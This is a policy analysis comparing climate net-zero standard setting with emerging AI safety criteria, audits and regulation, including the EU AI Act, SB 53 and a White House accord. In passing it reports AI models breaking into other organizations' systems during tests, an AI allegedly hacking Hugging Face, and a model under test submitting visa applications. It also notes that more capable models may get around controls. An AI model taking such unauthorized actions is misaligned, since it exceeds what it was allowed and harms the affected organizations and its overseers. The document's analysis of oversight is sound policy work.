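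The developer could also raise its threshold to 35 points the following year. If it documented and properly approved the change, the same model would then count as safe, and the certificate would still be valid. Timing also matters, because a developer may release several models between annual audits.

ISO 14001 has the same limitation for pollution. Both certificates still have some value, because an organization that records its test results and assigns responsibility for them is more likely to notice a problem. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A customer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had an orderly process for managing AI risks, but not that a particular Claude model was below a particular threshold.

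### European standards and the delay to the AI Act

In the European Union, formal standards have a larger role because the AI Act of 2024 relies on them. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of medical devices. These systems must, for example, have an appropriate level of accuracy and allow effective human oversight. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into details that engineers can apply. Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's official journal.

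Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC writes these standards. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organizations whose members are national bodies. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed the deadline at the end of April 2025. Its first draft harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only reached public comment in October 2025.

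That month CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. They let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to be published without the usual second vote if national members approved it at the comment stage. Skipping the second vote saves months, but it also removes the members' last chance to reject a text that has changed since they commented on it. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

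The delay led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that the law's rules for high-risk systems wait until standards or other guidance were available. The rules for most stand-alone systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, would apply no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery and toys, the rules would apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states both preferred to fix those two dates, which would give companies 16 more months for the first group and 12 for the second.

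None of this work produces thresholds for frontier models. A standard on the accuracy of hiring software does not help anyone decide whether a general-purpose model has become too capable at hacking. The EU has used another kind of document for frontier models.

### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail on how.

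The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the Act's obligations. Thirteen independent experts wrote it over about ten months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers, and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states then endorsed it as an adequate way to comply. No national standards body voted on it. Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard on the same obligations is published.

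A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before it puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

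The developer still defines the risk levels, but it must describe them in measurable terms and justify them, and the AI Office can challenge the justification. This is stricter than a purely voluntary framework, where a company doesn't need anyone else to accept its reasoning. Two developers can still set different limits for the same danger, much as two companies can set different Scope 3 thresholds under ISO's draft net-zero standard.

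Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law behind it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's law on frontier frameworks

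California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

The legislature left the thresholds to developers. A developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses them, how it decides on safeguards and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The framework must also describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name any standards that the developer must follow. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42001, the Frontier Model Forum's reports or both, and choose which parts to include.

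If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026 is therefore lawful if the company explains it, but a developer may not publish one policy and follow another. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but it makes a voluntary framework legally enforceable.

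Developers also face ordinary lawsuits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI over its AI hacking the platform Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer misuse, so they do not need to show that OpenAI broke a safety commitment.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models got into other organizations' systems during tests.

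Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
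3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

Large companies organize their financial controls in a similar way. A bank's managers run the controls, its internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines them, and a board committee reads the results. But the outside firm can check the bank's accounts against detailed accounting rules that the bank did not write. The Accord has no such rules yet, and its signatories have only agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

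The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house model safety team, an outside auditor, and a public plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

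The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the two sides may well agree on the scope and price of an audit before either knows what standards the auditor will apply. The auditors can start work later, however, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

### Who is writing the minimum standards

Neither the White House nor the companies have publicly said who sets the standards. The best clue is in the White House statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, perhaps after consulting the others.

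The government could still influence the text. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and he and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the Accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. But it commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027. The companies' standards are due about two weeks earlier, so they may be in place before the government has decided what it wants.

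If each company does write its own standards, they could differ widely. Suppose one developer monitors every task its agents carry out and investigates each alarm within an hour, while another samples one task in a hundred and investigates within a week. If both follow their own rules, their auditors can accurately report that the controls are working as intended, even though the second developer could miss an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

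The Accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might take a favorable report as approval of the whole system. Desai's company, Schellman, issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and would gain business from the rules she wants because it sells accredited AI audits. Her criticism is still sound, because formal standards bodies settled these questions for other audits before clients began to rely on those audits. ISO/IEC 42006 settles them for firms that certify AI management systems, but the Accord does not require signatories to use a firm that meets it.

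She adds that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while audit firms know how to test controls and evidence. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could meet its commitment by hiring only one kind.

### What follows if a signatory fails

The Accord creates no legal duty, and the administration announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That doesn't describe the four layers very well, since no company inspects another in any of them. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the developer's board.

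The task force has taken a harder tone about incidents. In October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report breaches and similar problems to the government. The leaders did not name a penalty, but a company that wants federal contracts has reason to take the warning seriously.

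The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a developer that failed to hire an auditor by 31 December would break only a public promise to the President. It could be hard to tell whether a company had kept the later promises, because the Accord, as Mascellino summarizes it, does not require the company to publish its minimum standards or the auditor's report.

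### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent body that could take over this work. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing the idea with the other two companies, and that it came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, as Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing a report by The Information and later reports. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

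If it does all this, it will resemble SBTi more closely than anything that exists now, because one body would write criteria for several developers and decide who may check them. But SBTi's founders set it up to judge other organizations' targets, whereas these three developers would be setting up a body to judge themselves.

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. It has this power because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. The developers originally wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without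 that oversight and have not explained how their body would enforce its standards. Unless Congress makes membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a rule could leave.

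## Arguments for and against setting AI safety criteria in formal standards bodies

Formal standards bodies, private specialists and governments could each write the criteria for AI safety commitments. Alternatively, a private or government-backed group could write the first draft and a formal body could take over once the methods have settled. Experience with net-zero criteria offers some evidence on each option, but AI differs from emissions in ways that affect the choice.

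### Reach and independence in formal bodies

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early case for setting AI standards through ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). He feared that countries would loosen their rules to attract AI companies, and that developers racing each other would neglect precautions. These bodies could help with the first problem because countries with opposed interests already negotiate in them. Standards could help with the second because a developer that publicly commits to a known procedure shows its rivals something about how it works without revealing its research.

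Formal standards can be adopted widely. By 2017 ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had spread to 171 countries, although certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. Wide adoption is less useful for frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. But some of the companies likely to compete at the frontier are Chinese, and a body set up by American developers would have little authority over them. China and the United States both take part in the AI committee that ISO shares with the IEC, which had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025).

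Cihon also relied on the trade rules that favor international standards, but he acknowledged that they would not spread a standard for basic AI research and that scholars disagree about whether they apply to purely digital goods. A country may also depart from a standard for urgent reasons of safety or national security, which a government could easily cite for frontier models. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol entered disclosure laws without help from trade rules, so a private standard for AI probably could too.

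A bigger problem is getting companies to adopt the standard. Cihon separates standards that spread by themselves from those that need enforcement. A laptop maker follows the Wi-Fi standard because its laptops wouldn't connect otherwise. A factory pays to follow a pollution standard, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so somebody has to reward the factory for complying or compel it to comply.

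AI has both kinds of standard. In April 2025, Google released A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents work with one another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that some 150 organizations adopted it even though no standards body had yet produced an equivalent. Safety criteria are more like the pollution standard, so ISO's success with shipping containers, which every port wants to be the same size, is little reason to expect developers to adopt its safety criteria.

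ISO gives each country one vote, which helps keep its standards independent of any one developer, but large companies have ways around this. Cihon describes how Microsoft placed experts on several national committees to get ISO to adopt its Open XML document format. In Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, some described technology companies doing the same with AI. One contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Others said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent. A formal AI standard could therefore suit the large companies that took part but lack the knowledge of those that build the most advanced models.

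### Private specialists and the freedom to be strict

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They say publishing more information is not enough, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also doubt that governments alone would have the skills and agility to do the work. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in the outcome.

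Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a model's internals, training process and safety records, interview staff, and choose their own measures instead of just confirming that the company applied its own. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so even a very good auditor cannot promise that a developer is hiding nothing.

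A private body can also set criteria that most companies don't meet, because it doesn't need their votes. SBTi turned down Microsoft and Walmart and excludes companies that extract fossil fuels. A consensus body would find it harder to adopt criteria that most of an industry didn't expect to meet.

But SBTi also used its freedom to relax its criteria, making net-zero targets optional in version 2.0, whereas ISO's draft requires them. A private body's strictness depends partly on what it needs from companies. SBTi needs participants and their fees. A specialist AI body would also need access to models, which developers can refuse. Brundage and colleagues note that access now usually depends on individual contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of an assessment.

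### Governments and licensed regulators

Governments can compel a developer to hand over documents or keep a dangerous model off the market. Experience with climate claims supports giving them a role in AI safety. ISO's carbon neutrality standard standardized claims that products were "carbon neutral", but the European Union banned claims that relied on offsets.

A government also has information that a private body lacks. For example, details of how nuclear weapons work are classified, so a private validator could not write a thorough test of whether a model reveals them. The same is true to a lesser extent of intelligence about which hackers are trying to misuse AI and how.

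*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how government testing could lead to shared criteria. Public AI safety institutes would test new models, learn where their methods differed, and then standardize those methods. The British and American institutes had already agreed to build a common approach and run at least one joint test. Developers may welcome this, since they would rather face similar tests in each country.

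The main drawback is political, because the US administration has chosen a voluntary accord and a later administration could choose something else. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee usable criteria. The EU had to reconsider the timetable for its high-risk AI rules because the supporting standards were late.

A mixed arrangement would combine public power with private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the required outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. The regulators develop their own rules and technology, and compete for developers' business. In theory, they cannot compete by being lax, because a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcomes loses its license. In the later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), governments require companies to buy the regulators' services and can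 authorize the regulators to collect fines.

Judging licensed regulators by outcomes should work better for common harms than for rare ones. If a government wanted fewer accidents involving self-driving cars, it could count the accidents under each regulator. But suppose one regulator's rules allow a 1-in-100 chance per year that a model helps cause a pandemic, and another's allow 1 in 10,000. After five years, most likely neither would have had such a pandemic, and the government could not tell from outcomes which license to withdraw.

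The small number of developers is also a problem. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of regulators, suggests there might be many fewer regulators than AI companies. With half a dozen frontier developers, that would mean one or two regulators, too few to form much of a market.

### Private drafts first, formal standards later

Software companies have often developed a standard themselves and then handed it to ISO. Cihon's examples are the C programming language, from Bell Laboratories, and Adobe's PDF format. Approved outside organizations can also submit finished specifications for national bodies to vote on, and more than 100 of these specifications have become ISO/IEC standards. Cihon suggests that AI researchers develop safety standards separately and then transfer them.

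*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers first agree, through the Frontier Model Forum, on early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. ISO and the IEC would then refine the list.

The Forum already supports a formal standards project. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and campaigners to help write an American standard on the risks unique to frontier AI. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project. The ISO/IEC committee also has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). The item's editor, James Gealy, works for SaferAI, which specializes in AI risk management.

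The climate field has followed a similar sequence several times. ISO's 2022 net-zero guidelines borrowed from Race to Zero, its carbon neutrality standard replaced a British specification, and it is now merging its accounting standards with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. This worked best where the private bodies already had a working method, such as one for counting emissions.

Environmental groups and the UN had a large part in writing the early net-zero criteria, which applied to other organizations, whereas the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum would be drafting safety criteria for themselves. A formal committee could correct a weak draft, but it would start from the developers' choice of what to measure.

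Public bodies could reduce this risk by writing the first drafts. The US standards agency NIST has tried "zero drafts", early texts that a wide range of people can comment on before a formal committee starts work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, suggests a joint group with ISO and the IEC to prepare a list of risks and a testing framework. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the standards bodies and the government AI safety institutes were weak, even though the institutes were already writing test specifications.

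### No equivalent of a tonne

Companies and campaigners can disagree about a climate target and still agree on what a tonne of CO2-equivalent is. The shared unit makes differences in accounting visible, but it doesn't settle every accounting question, since the furniture maker in the earlier examples could report three different correct totals. ISO can also use the unit to add up the emissions of whole industries and compare them with a global budget.

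AI risk has no such unit, and developers have not agreed on what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question and says standardized methods for assessing capabilities are still being developed.

A small change in the baseline can reverse a result. In the earlier example of a laboratory trial, 40% of novices succeeded with the model and 10% without it, and this 30-point difference crossed the developer's 20-point threshold. Suppose the group without the model had only textbooks. If it could also use search engines and an older AI model, perhaps 25% would succeed, and the difference would be only 15 points. Both baselines are defensible, but the model would be judged dangerous only with the first.

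AI safety criteria can work without a single unit for all risks. A standard could set separate thresholds for help with biology and help with hacking, without combining them. But each threshold needs an agreed test, whereas net-zero criteria could largely rely on existing agreed ways to measure emissions.

Missing a target also has different consequences for emissions and for AI safety. SBTi and ISO both give companies time to catch up, which is reasonable when a firm has emitted a few thousand tonnes too many. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to draft US guidance on testing AI, warns that harm from advanced models may be irreversible and happen quickly on a large scale. If a developer releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, making the next model safer will not make up for it. Criteria for the most serious AI risks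 should therefore not copy the "best-efforts" rule or the adjustment periods.

### A validator with six clients

SBTi has so many clients that it can turn one away without losing much income. An AI validator would have far fewer. Stan lists only six companies that have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. If one validator served all six and charged them equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. The validator's staff would know that a harsh report could lose them that income, even if the developer never threatened to leave.

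Competition among auditors might make this worse, because a developer could choose the most accommodating one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article by a professional auditor, warns that careful auditors need rules to stop careless ones from undercutting them. He would benefit from such rules, but a developer that wants only a favorable report does have reason to choose the cheaper auditor.

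Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US board that oversees the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and the oversight body could assign an auditor to each of them, so that no developer could punish an auditor by taking its business elsewhere.

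Having few clients also makes closer audits possible. A well-funded AI auditor could send a team of specialists to spend months inside each of six companies, which SBTi could not do for 11,000.

### Secret evidence

Outsiders can check much of SBTi's work by reading a company's emissions report and recalculating its targets, as researchers at NewClimate Institute do. An AI developer can't always publish the equivalent evidence. A full account of how a model helped novices with a dangerous procedure might teach the procedure, and a detailed description of security controls could help someone steal the model. If test questions become public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the test stops measuring anything useful.

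Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The evaluation group METR has already reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report under a similar arrangement. Readers of the public version still have to trust the reviewer about whatever the company withheld.

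The criteria can remain public even if the test items are secret. ISO or a private body could publish the threshold, the required quality of the test and the qualifications of the testers, while a government institute or licensed auditor held the test items. Secrecy makes the choice of checker more important than in the climate field, because outsiders are less able to catch the checker's mistakes. Letting companies check their own claims, as ISO's draft net-zero standard does, would be particularly risky for AI safety.

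### A hundredfold in two years

ISO took 24 months to get from announcing its net-zero standard to publishing a draft for comment. That delay did not make the draft obsolete, since a furniture factory in 2026 works much as it did in 2024, but AI models change much faster.

METR measures models by their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 6.7 times in 24 months, growing about 100-fold.

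At that rate, the time horizon would grow by these amounts while each body did its work:

| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's 2022 net-zero workshop | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | About 10 months | 7 times |
| SBTi version 2.0 | About 24 months | 100 times |
| ISO 14060, announcement to public draft | 24 months | 100 times |
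| A standard that takes 36 months | 36 months | 1,000 times |

Private processes can also be slow. A private AI body that consulted and tested as thoroughly as SBTi would fall just as far behind. The EU's independent experts were faster, partly because they did not need national standards bodies to approve their text.

The hundredfold figure depends on the trend continuing for two years, which nobody can guarantee. It depends less on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would make the growth over 24 months about 70-fold or 170-fold, respectively. The level of the horizon is less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift it by a factor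 of 2.3 in either direction.

A hundredfold increase in task length also doesn't mean a hundredfold increase in ability or danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to discount past progress more than future progress, because the best models are now well beyond that range. METR puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

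Some parts of a standard would age more slowly than that. A rule that a model may not raise novices' success by more than 20 points would mean the same in two years, although more models might break it. Tests age much faster. In March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, a set of four-hour software tasks could have separated ordinary models from unusually capable ones. By November 2026 the best public models could do most of those tasks, so the test would have been little help in telling which of those models was more dangerous. Safeguards can age too, because a more capable model may get around controls that stopped its predecessor.

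### Stable procedures and changeable thresholds

The usual reply to the speed problem is to split the criteria between two documents. A formal standard would specify how a developer must choose thresholds, test models and respond to the results. A separate document would contain the current tests and thresholds and could be revised every few months.

Roberts and Ziosi think formal bodies should write "trailing-edge" standards, which cover management and processes for well-understood problems, and leave "leading-edge" technical specifications to faster groups such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes. They studied standards on fairness in language models and do not claim that their findings apply to every AI risk. But the case for splitting the work this way seems stronger for dangerous capabilities, where the tests change even faster.

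Roberts and Ziosi argue against keeping everything in ISO and relying on its quicker procedures, because these are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny, which makes them easier for companies to capture. Their interviewees also described a conflict between speed and openness, since newcomers who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened questions the committee had nearly agreed on.

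ISO's draft net-zero standard already leaves the pace of emissions cuts to outside pathways and sets only the seven tests that a pathway must pass. If the International Energy Agency revises its scenario, a company can use the new version without waiting for ISO's members to vote.

This shows that a formal committee can write such a split into a draft standard, but whether the split works is not yet known, because no company has used the final text. The split is also incomplete, because ISO copied the numbers from one IEA scenario into the standard's annex on emissions budgets, where they will go out of date.

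The arrangement also depends on the IEA and others having pathways ready for ISO to use. For Scope 3 emissions, where methods for turning pathways into targets are still developing, ISO let companies decide which sources were significant. Frontier AI is closer to the Scope 3 case. If ISO applied its seven tests to AI thresholds today, a developer's own framework would fail the test of independence, and guidance from the Frontier Model Forum would have the same problem as a trade association's pathway.

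Procedures can go out of date too, though more slowly. A rule to test each model before its public release can become inadequate, because developers may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover such internal use. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. A formal standard could include that rule without naming any test or threshold. An auditor's approval would then expire when, for example, the developer gave the model new tools, even if the next annual audit were ten months away.

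The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covers part of the stable half. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* finds that international standards are systematic but often abstract, and that they were not written with frontier AI in mind. It recommends combining them with the more specific methods in developers' safety frameworks. That would give the standard up-to-date content, but developers would still choose their own thresholds as long as each writes its own framework.
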